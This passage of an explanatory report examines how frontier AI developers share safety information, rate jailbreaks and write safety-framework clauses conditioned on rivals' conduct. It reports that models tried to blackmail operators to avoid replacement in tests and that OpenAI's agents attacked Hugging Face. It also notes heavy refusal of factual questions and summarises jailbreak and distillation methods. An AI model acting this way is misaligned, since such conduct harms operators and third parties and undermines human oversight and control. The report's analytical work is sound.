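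Only members have seats on the Forum's board, one each. Most of the directors work in policy or public affairs at their companies. Any decision to discipline a member would fall to that member and its five competitors. The competitors have some reason to be strict, but each also knows that it could face discipline itself.

### What the 2025 agreement covers

The founders tasked the Forum with setting up secure ways to share safety information, but the members took 20 months to sign an agreement. In the meantime, the Forum started with material that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards), the Forum notified researchers at the other companies. It did the same with OpenAI's reports on malicious users.

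The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (28 March 2025) describes a voluntary, members-only arrangement for sharing three categories of information. The table's last column adds what a competitor might learn besides the warning itself.

| Category | What a member may pass on | What the warning may also reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, inputs designed to fool a model, ways to corrupt its training data | Weak points in the sender's own product |
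| Threats | Signs of an attempt to break into or manipulate a model, the methods used, the likely culprits | That someone attacked the sender, perhaps successfully |
| Capabilities of concern | Evidence that a model could help make biological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act on its own | How advanced the sender's unreleased models are |

Suppose Anthropic discovers wording that makes Claude help with a cyberattack, and suspects that it works on other models too. Under the agreement, Anthropic may send the wording and some examples to the other five companies in confidence. OpenAI can then test the wording on its own models, train them to resist it and set its monitoring to detect it.

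The agreement also restricts what OpenAI may do with the examples. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses. Members may use what they receive to:

- detect threats
- develop models more safely
- prepare for incidents
- evaluate models
- improve safeguards
- do safety research
- write internal safety policies
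- monitor for misuse
- find flaws in their own systems

OpenAI could not use the examples to build a better hacking tool for sale. This limit is hard to enforce because researchers can't forget a technique they have seen, but it gives the sender's lawyers a reason to approve the exchange. The Forum also designed the arrangement to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law.

The Forum has published summaries of the agreement but not its full text. It says the agreement "enables" members to share information, but the summaries mention no requirement to report a flaw and no deadline for reporting one. A member could therefore apparently keep quiet about a danger to stay ahead without breaching the agreement, even though doing so would breach the Race Avoidance Principle.

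The three categories also leave out the conduct the principle addresses. A member can warn its rivals about a jailbreak without telling them that it has cut its own testing to a week. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can often keep to a safe pace only if they learn quickly when a competitor has exceeded it. To do so, they would need to know about one another's test plans, training runs and internal use of new models, and the agreement covers none of these.

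The narrow scope of this sharing looks wiser if, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing who is ahead makes a race more dangerous. Sharing a jailbreak reveals little about who is ahead, but a company told that a rival's unreleased model can find thousands of software flaws also learns how far behind it is. The warning may be worth that risk because defenders need time to prepare, but the leading company has a commercial reason to delay it.

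Governments receive nothing under the agreement, although the founding mandate included them. The Forum wants to keep information sharing separate from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority of a serious event. It argues that companies would share less if warning competitors could trigger a legal duty to report. This is probably right about how company lawyers behave, but the separation also means that six competitors could know of a serious weakness in their products while no public body did. The Forum says companies should report serious incidents to regulators under separate, precise rules, but this protects the public only where a government has made such rules.

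### What members have exchanged

In February 2026 the Forum reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum's *Progress Update* reported that it had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, requests that could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. Three months later, the Forum added that the exchanges had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

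These statements give no figures and no examples of a specific flaw that a company fixed. Outsiders cannot tell how many warnings members have exchanged, and must rely on the word of an organisation that its members control. Some secrecy is necessary, because a published jailbreak helps attackers. But the Forum could safely publish the number of warnings, the usual delay between discovery and warning, and the share of recipients that fixed the problem.

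The best-documented use of the Forum concerns unauthorized *distillation*, which threatens members' profits as well as safety. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Companies often do this with their own models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information on Chinese competitors that distilled models without permission.

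The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, published that February, describes the methods. A copier may ask a model thousands of hard questions and collect its step-by-step reasoning as training material, or have it correct another model's reasoning. It may also ask the model to grade answers and explain the grades. Each request can look innocent, and honest customers make similar ones. Developers have good reason to share what they see, because a copier that spreads its questions over three companies' services might escape each company's notice, while the three together could recognise the pattern.

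The Forum presents such copying as a safety problem because the copy may acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. A model that learns advanced coding this way may have had little of the training that teaches the original to refuse to write malware. This argument is sound, but American developers would presumably object just as much to a copy with every safeguard intact, since it would still take their customers. The case shows that fierce rivals can cooperate through the Forum within months when cooperation serves both safety and profit. It is poor evidence that they would do so when a warning would cost the sender money, which is the situation the Race Avoidance Principle addresses.

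Chinese developers are absent from the Forum, and bringing them in is now harder because the Forum helps its members defend themselves against some of the companies that would have to join for its warnings to reach the whole industry. In February, the Forum planned to test sharing information with frontier developers outside its membership, and in May it was still working on this.

### Does the Forum set a minimum?

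The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists the criteria for joining. A company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks and disclose its guidelines for dealing with them. It must support safety research, including third-party evaluations, and help fund the Forum for at least three years. It must also show that it has safety reviews that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment".

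That last requirement addresses the central concern of Principle 5, but a company can meet it with a review board that has the authority to delay a launch, even if the board has never delayed one. The criteria also set no minimum length or depth of testing and no penalty for members that fall short after joining. The Forum's list of news and publications includes no comment on OpenAI's missing safety report for GPT-4.1 or Google's late one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both companies remained members. Meserole or the other members may have complained in private.

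By the end of July 2026, the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports on subjects such as capability tests, safeguards and outside assessments. Eight of the briefs have "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in the title. The briefs mostly describe what members already do or are coming to agree on. The Forum wrote its 2024 brief on security to explain how companies were protecting their models. Its 2025 brief on biological risk describes an emerging consensus about when a model may need further assessment or stronger safeguards.

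These descriptions begin to fill the gap in written standards that existed in 2017. A new developer can now read how established ones test for biological risks, and a regulator can turn common practice into a rule. A company that does much less than the others will also find that harder to justify. But because six competitors must all accept the text, it will seldom require anything that one of them is unwilling to do.

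In November 2026, the Forum released its newest product, a scale for measuring jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* says assessors score a jailbreak on four points: how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, and how easy it is to use and to discover. A jailbreak that a novice could find and use to write working attack software would rank far above one that takes an expert weeks and yields a few hints. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, likened the method to CVSS, the system security teams use to score ordinary software flaws.

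Common ratings would help companies fix the worst problems first and make it harder for any of them to play down a serious flaw. Five members supplied supportive statements for the release, but Meta did not. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores, and it is taking public comments until 21 December. When it announced the method, it did not specify a score at which a developer must repair or withdraw a model.

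Members' safeguards still differ widely. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the safeguards on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 could each be broken for under $300, while those on the Anthropic and OpenAI models it tested held. Google had by then belonged to the sharing agreement for more than a year. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting entirely of defences that developers already use.

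The Forum has not named any member that delayed a launch, lengthened its tests or dropped a plan because of the Forum's work. Such a case may exist, since a company that changed its plans after a private warning would have little reason to publicize it.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum's founders and several philanthropic donors set up the $12 million AI Safety Fund in late 2023. The Forum reports that the fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025. The Forum took over managing the fund after its previous manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

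Some of the money has paid for tests that any developer can use. The research group SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions, many with photographs or microscope images, that measures whether a model can help solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. Such tests save each company from paying experts to write its own, and they let outsiders compare companies on the same questions.

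Paying for a test, however, does not commit a donor to using it or to holding back a model that does badly on it. The fund is also tiny by the industry's standards. In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least 2,500 times as much from investors.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic had a more thorough exchange outside the Forum. In June and early July 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's already released models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company turned off some of the external filters that would have interfered with the other's tests. They published their results on 27 August.

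Anthropic used simulations to test whether the models would flatter users, help with crimes, resist being shut down or undermine human oversight. It found that o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help simulated users with drug production, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail their operators to avoid being replaced, when the scenario gave them a strong motive and an obvious opportunity.

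OpenAI concentrated on conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, false statements and deception. Claude was good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but it resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual knowledge, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, which reduced their errors but made them less useful. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

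The exercise let each company see a small part of a competitor's safety work. Each tried methods on the other's models that the other's staff had not designed, and each published some findings unflattering to itself. Anthropic's praise of o3 is especially credible because Anthropic had no commercial reason for it. But all the models were already on sale, so the tests could not delay a release, and neither company learned how long the other had spent on testing beforehand. Each company knew its own models and tests best, so close comparisons of their results are unreliable.

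The exchange took place while relations between the companies were poor. In early August, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's staff had broken Anthropic's terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. Rivals can evidently cooperate on safety during a commercial dispute, at least when they give up little by doing so.

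Both companies called the exercise a pilot, but they do not seem to have published a second round. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). It is unclear whether they are testing one another's models again.

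### Confidential warnings and enforceable rules

The Forum defends its narrow scope by arguing that information sharing depends on trust, and that companies soon stop contributing if they fear a fine, a lawsuit or an advantage for a competitor. Restricting the subject to a few severe risks also lets it bring together the engineers who work on them. Members would probably report fewer mistakes to a forum that punished them.

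*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cites two critics of self-regulation: Bill Gates, who said it was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive. They were speaking of the industry in general, but the objection also applies to the Forum, because its board consists entirely of the companies it would have to judge.

The two positions are compatible if one body collects safety information and another enforces the rules. In American aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots and others, while the Federal Aviation Administration handles enforcement. On this view, the Forum's lack of penalties is a fault only if nobody else can impose them.

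OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with fellow Forum founders Anthropic and Google to create a separate standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The Forum's mandates already include supporting the development of standards, so the plan suggests that these companies do not expect the Forum to do the job alone.

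Stan reports that the three AI companies modelled the new body on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine and expel its members, and a federal agency supervises it. The companies had wanted federal oversight too, but went ahead without it after a draft presidential order failed to win enough support within the administration. They hope to launch the body by early 2027, but have not yet said what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

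## What do safety frameworks promise if a rival is less careful?

Until an outside body can enforce common rules, a developer's response to a careless rival depends mostly on its own safety framework, the published policy that sets out which safeguards each model capability requires. Several of these policies make the developer's duties depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival builds a dangerous model without comparable ones, as long as OpenAI remains the more careful of the two. Anthropic keeps a fixed minimum of safeguards whatever its rivals do, but it promises to hold back its most advanced models only in certain competitive situations.

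These clauses affect what counts as corner-cutting. A developer that uses one has not broken its own standard, because that standard already allowed for lower safeguards. Critics would have to show that it fell short of an industry-accepted standard, and few of those exist yet.

### Anthropic's exceptions from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. By early 2026, 11 other companies had adopted one, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

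Anthropic (2023) based its Responsible Scaling Policy loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for work with dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, matched a set of dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they required. A model reached ASL-3, for example, if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to secure its systems well enough that criminal hackers were unlikely to steal it. Anthropic could release the model only if experts had tried to extract dangerous help from it and failed. The company promised to pause training or delay the release if its models advanced faster than its safeguards, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

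Anthropic said in a footnote that it would measure a model's danger against a world without other companies' language models, so a rival's dangerous model could not make Anthropic's own acceptable. It said it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom.

The policy had one exception for the conduct of others. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state or other clearly bad actor advancing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help to stop it. A commercial competitor with poor tests would not have met this description. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments, and would explain its case publicly as far as possible.

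In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic renewed its promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But Williams and Freund point out that the exception became much wider in this second version. In the May 2025 edition, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and work hard to persuade the US government to regulate.

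In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its rules to help avert a disaster. By 2025, it could loosen them if doing so would add little harm. The later exception set no lower limit, so Anthropic could in principle have lowered its standards to match its rival's. Few readers probably noticed this, because the exception was in a footnote to a paragraph on how the company amends its policy.

### OpenAI's four conditions

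OpenAI put its own clause in the main text of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. A model that reaches the High level in any of these needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development.

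Another developer might build or release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company announced that in such a case "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI set four conditions for doing so:

1. It must rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this.
2. It must judge that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
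3. It must publicly acknowledge the change.
4. It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

The change may affect only the capability in question. If a rival released a model that could plan biological attacks, OpenAI could not cite the release as a reason to relax its rules on hacking.

This clause is stricter than Anthropic's footnote of the same spring. OpenAI has to confirm something that has already happened, while Anthropic could act on a forecast. OpenAI must also announce the change, which lets outsiders challenge it, and must stay more protective than the rival, so it can't simply copy the rival's safeguards. However, OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met each condition. If the rival had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could also give up most of its own and still be more protective.

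A careless rival can also influence OpenAI's decisions without the clause. Before a launch, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the planned safeguards are sufficient. It considers, among other things, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, and any public evidence of how well those companies protect them. OpenAI has not committed to acknowledging this step publicly. The group could therefore accept somewhat weaker safeguards because a competitor's model was already on the market, and outsiders might never learn that the comparison had affected the decision.

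In their February 2025 frameworks, Google DeepMind and Meta took account of competitors in other ways. Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This condition is looser than OpenAI's because Google DeepMind did not promise to remain the more careful company. Meta reserved its highest risk level for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a model could in principle fall below that level because a rival's model already offered the same help.

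### When another company's carelessness is a good reason

The argument behind the clauses is that a developer adds little danger if a rival has already created the same danger. This is often right for deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will use whichever model gives it most readily, so once one company offers that help to anyone who asks, another company's filters on the same information protect far fewer people.

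The argument is much weaker for accidents. A system that escapes its developer's control adds to any danger from a competitor's system. OpenAI's agents would have done just as much harm at Hugging Face if another company had monitored its own agents even more poorly. A rival's carelessness is therefore a bad reason to relax monitoring or containment. Yet OpenAI's clause doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of danger, and it covers AI self-improvement, where loss of control is a central worry.

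Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose one careless developer creates a 10% risk of disaster, and five others each add one percentage point by lowering their safeguards. Each of the five can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they raise the risk to about 15%. OpenAI's condition on overall risk would prevent this only if the company also accounted for how other developers would probably respond to its decision.

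### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic rewrote its policy completely in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It kept its existing safeguards but dropped the commitment to pause if it could not make a more dangerous model acceptably safe.

Its main reason was a collective action problem. Anthropic had promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, but society faces the combined risk from all of them. Anthropic now argued that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

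Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons when it announced the rewrite. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but it was hard to persuade them with uncertain results.

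American policy had also come to favour competitiveness over safety rules. And a company acting alone might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for more advanced models. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND that describes its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund mention another problem with the old policy. If admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to stop work, the company had a reason not to admit it. A strict rule might therefore have made the company's own risk assessments less honest.

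The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could help a well-funded team develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic commits to protections at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more kinds of use. It will also identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and recommend countermeasures to policymakers. Its recommendation for the industry is more demanding. Each developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing its model will not make even well-funded attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security close to RAND's second-highest level. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations on its own.

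ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic activated in May 2025, are now the main fixed minimum. They include filters that detect dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass those filters, and defences against theft. Anthropic also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for its safety work. The company may miss those goals without breaching the policy.

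The collective action argument has some support in the theory of AI races, but Anthropic's version is stronger than most models support. In Gan's model, a developer that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, but it still makes a catastrophe less likely. Anthropic claims that a lone pause could make the world less safe than no pause at all. This may be true if the developer that pauses is much more careful than those that continue, a difference Gan's model leaves out. The claim depends on how much safer Anthropic is than its closest competitors. In the Future of Life Institute's July index, Anthropic was only modestly ahead of OpenAI but far ahead of xAI, so the claim is more convincing for a race against xAI.

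### What would still make Anthropic wait

An appendix to the new policy lists three situations in which Anthropic's duties depend on its competitors.

| Scenario | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, when Anthropic has one or is about to | Delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
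| Competitors with strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay its own highly capable models until it can |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

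A model counts as "highly capable" here if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also counts if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing much of the research. Doubling means two years' normal progress in one, so if the effective scale of training had been growing ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if the overall pace of progress stays the same, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

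The two duties to delay therefore apply only at a very advanced stage, roughly when Gan's "takeoff period" begins. A company that started negotiating or building safeguards only then would have little time, although Anthropic's other commitments apply earlier.

The policy's *Anthropic in the lead* scenario comes closest to the old promise to pause, but the duty to wait depends on a significant lead, and waiting shrinks that lead. Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead and regards anything over three months as significant. If its rivals maintain their speed, it would wait about five months at most. That could still be valuable. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a developer with a large lead has room to take more precautions, and this scenario would require Anthropic to take them.

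The scenario with careful competitors is the policy's most direct form of conditional cooperation, since Anthropic promises to be as careful as they are. But it requires strong evidence about all of them, so one careless company would release Anthropic from this particular duty. If there were five relevant competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of having good enough safeguards, the chance that all five would qualify is only 33%.

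*General upleveling* has the lowest threshold and can apply to existing models. If OpenAI published a cheap filter that blocked jailbreaks much better than Anthropic's, Anthropic would have to try to match it. This helps spread good safeguards, but it doesn't push either company to adopt an expensive safeguard that both need and neither wants to pay for first.

None of the three situations covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, although that is when developers have the strongest reason to cut corners. OpenAI's Charter left out a similar case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause even when the appendix does not require one. According to Anthropic (2026), it made this freedom explicit in April after readers asked for clearer language. But this freedom does not assure rivals that Anthropic will pause.

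Anthropic must at least explain itself in such a race. If it judges the industry's risk to be high and goes ahead partly because other companies pose similar dangers, its Risk Report has to address four matters:

- how its capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how that comparison affected its decision
- what good it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

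If the comparison with rivals played a major role, Anthropic must get the report approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body it consults on safety policy. These duties make it harder for Anthropic to quietly use rivals as an excuse, but they do not set a level of risk at which it has to stop.

OpenAI and Anthropic also treat missing information about rivals in opposite ways. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival is careless. Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement does little to supply that information, since it does not cover members' test plans. OpenAI's policy is therefore stricter when little is known about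 rivals, but Anthropic's minimum is fixed, while OpenAI's could fall with the safeguards of whichever rival it uses for comparison.

### Two labs with the same clause

An example with invented numbers shows how such clauses can support caution or undermine it. Labs A and B each choose high or low safeguards for every new model. The table gives a lab's payoff from one release.

| The lab's own choice | Rival has high safeguards | Rival has low safeguards |
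|---|---|---|
| High safeguards | 4 | 0 |
| Low safeguards | 3 | 2 |

If both labs have high safeguards and one lowers its own, that lab's payoff falls from 4 to 3. If both have low safeguards and only one raises its own, that lab's payoff falls from 2 to 0. Both arrangements are therefore stable, although each lab's payoff is twice as high when both have high safeguards.

Each lab has a clause that lets it lower its safeguards if it thinks its rival has probably done so. Let p be the probability that the rival has high safeguards. High safeguards are worth 4p on average, and low ones are worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. The lab does better with high safeguards when p is above two-thirds.

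Now suppose that both labs are careful, and that A is 90% sure that B is. A cannot see B's safeguards, so it watches whether B publishes its safety reports on time. A careful lab is late with one report in five, and a careless lab with four in five. B publishes a report late because its staff are busy, and A's confidence falls to 69%, barely enough to keep its safeguards high. Then B is late again, A's confidence drops to 36%, and A lowers its safeguards under the clause.

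B had been careful all along, but it lowers its safeguards when it sees that A has done so, which makes A's mistaken belief come true. Both labs now receive 2 instead of 4, and neither can get back to 4 alone, because a lab that returned to high safeguards by itself would receive 0.

A stricter standard of proof makes this mistake less likely. If A had to be 95% sure that B was careless, it would need to see four late reports in a row. A careful lab is late twice in a row 4% of the time, but four times in a row only 0.16% of the time. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation works this way. The drawback is that if B really is careless, A has to wait for at least two more releases and receives 0 instead of 2 for each.

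The starting point also matters. Suppose both labs begin with weak safeguards, and each promises to strengthen them once it has strong evidence that the other has done so. Strong safeguards would still be stable if both labs adopted them, but each would be waiting for the other to move. Williams and Freund see a similar change of starting point in Anthropic's policy, which used to start from strong future safeguards that the company might lower if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker safeguards that the company will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic's fixed minimum limits how bad the low-safeguard arrangement can be, and the duty that comes with a clear lead requires the company to move first in that one situation.

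If two labs each made OpenAI's promise to stay more careful than a careless rival, they could still lower their safeguards in a spiral, because each can believe it is the more careful one even though only one can be. Suppose both labs start with safeguards that rate 10 on some scale, and each underestimates the other by two points because some protections are invisible from outside. A thinks B is at 8, so it drops to 9. B thinks A is at 7, so it drops to 8. A then thinks B is at 6 and drops to 7, and the decline continues, with each lab sincerely believing at every step that it is still the more careful one.

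If A published good evidence that it was really at 9, B would have little reason to drop further. OpenAI's duty to share supporting information is therefore at least as important as its duty to stay ahead. Sharing will help only if the information is detailed enough for a competitor to check, and frontier developers have been disclosing less.

Real companies have more than two choices and more than one rival. They may also care about safety for its own sake, which would lower the confidence they need to stay careful. The example still shows that such a clause can work as a threat that keeps both labs careful, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, rather than as a plan to cut corners, provided that each lab sees the other's conduct clearly enough.

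### The dispute over the clauses

Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was among the critics of OpenAI's clause. To critics such as Tegmark and the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, these passages seem to let companies lower their standards to those of the least careful developer. A safety rule is most useful when following it would put a company at a competitive disadvantage, and a rule that can be relaxed in that situation may restrain the company only when it would have been careful anyway. Managers and investors who know about the exception can also push the company to use it.

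Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, two of Anthropic's founders, defend conditional commitments by arguing that a careful developer that stops alone hands the lead to careless ones. This defence is stronger for a pause than for ordinary safeguards. A company that stops training for a year may well fall behind, but one that keeps filters against biological weapons on its products loses much less. Anthropic reported that it had introduced its ASL-3 safeguards alone at reasonable cost. Its 2026 policy largely reflects this difference by keeping those safeguards unconditional. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, lets the company lower its safeguards in response to a rival, although the fear of losing the lead is a weaker excuse for that than for refusing to pause.

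Williams and Freund were at first concerned by Anthropic's rewrite but became more positive as they studied it. They saw three options for a company that no longer expected to keep its promise. It could pause as promised and fall behind. It could keep the promise on paper and later use the exception, but then it would be tempted to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly, explain why and accept other duties. They preferred the third option, and especially valued the Risk Reports because these also cover important models that Anthropic uses only internally.

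They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because under the promise such a release would have done more damage to its reputation. They argued that an actual pause would also have been a credible warning and might have moved others to act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the danger too high and then justifies a release would have much less effect.

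Williams and Freund were less worried about this loss than other critics, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and partly because the old exception had always made the promise conditional. But many people had read the promise as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. Williams and Freund accept that some of these people now trust its new commitments less. The promise was widely read, while the exception sat in an obscure footnote, and the two seem hard to reconcile. Anthropic benefited from the impression of a firm commitment, so it should have made the exception more prominent.

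In theory, the change could also make competitors less likely to slow down. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, one firm's credible promise to put safety before speed leads its competitors to slow down too. Anthropic gave up little of this effect if competitors never believed it would pause, but if some did, the effect may have been worth more than a frank statement of the company's limits. There is no direct evidence of what OpenAI or Google believed.

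According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on anyone else, such as a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals, or board approval before it deployed models above a certain capability. Neither would have put a rival ahead. They also thought that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation to solve it. They noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its published reports. External review is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it.

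Their largest worry about the rest of the industry was that other developers would cite Anthropic's example and weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also retreated from earlier pause pledges, which fits this worry, but some of those retreats may have had other causes or come before Anthropic's.

### Has a developer ever used its clause?

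No developer appears to have publicly used a clause that allows it to lower its safeguards because a rival was careless. OpenAI would have to announce such a step. Anthropic said in July that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, which suggests that it had not used its exception either.

OpenAI came closest to a test in the summer of 2026. Its Preparedness Framework required it to halt development of a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached this level, and that it was pausing work and slowing the model down. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out plans to secure its research environments and expand its monitoring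 of how models reason. The new monitoring required about 20% more computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). By 1 September, the company had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described the stronger safeguards this required.

OpenAI therefore added safeguards at considerable expense while it was competing for the lead. This counts against the fear that a company will use its exception as soon as a rule becomes costly. But OpenAI would have struggled to show that a competitor was careless, because Anthropic, the rival with the best-known cyber-capable model, had restricted access to it and added protections. OpenAI was also under close scrutiny after its agents attacked Hugging Face. A harder test would come if a rival released a similar model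 to everyone without safeguards and began to take OpenAI's customers.

The clause may change, because OpenAI began rewriting the framework that August. The company also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European legal requirements. In it, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level until further measures reduce that risk, and it makes no exception for careless rivals. But OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. Safeguards that the law does not require could therefore still depend on what a competitor does.

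A developer that finds a rule too demanding can amend it, which is simpler than relying on a clause that depends on what competitors do. Anthropic's policy originally called for a round of dangerous-capability tests every three months. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late, then extended the interval to six months. It explained, sensibly, that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it removed attacks by sophisticated insiders from the list of threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It argued that the dangers in question did not depend much on theft by employees. Anthropic did not blame competition for either change. It did blame competition when it gave up its promise to pause in February 2026, but it cited what rivals might do and did not accuse any of them of having done it.

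## Have rivals agreed to common rules or a slower pace?

Leading AI companies have jointly promised tests, reports and audits, but they have never agreed on a common limit on pace. They made three main sets of joint safety promises, at the White House in 2023, in Seoul in 2024, and at the White House again in September 2026. Several chief executives began asking for a slower pace in the autumn of 2026, and by early December their companies were still discussing how to measure a slowdown.

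| Undertaking | Developers that joined | Limit on pace | Check on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
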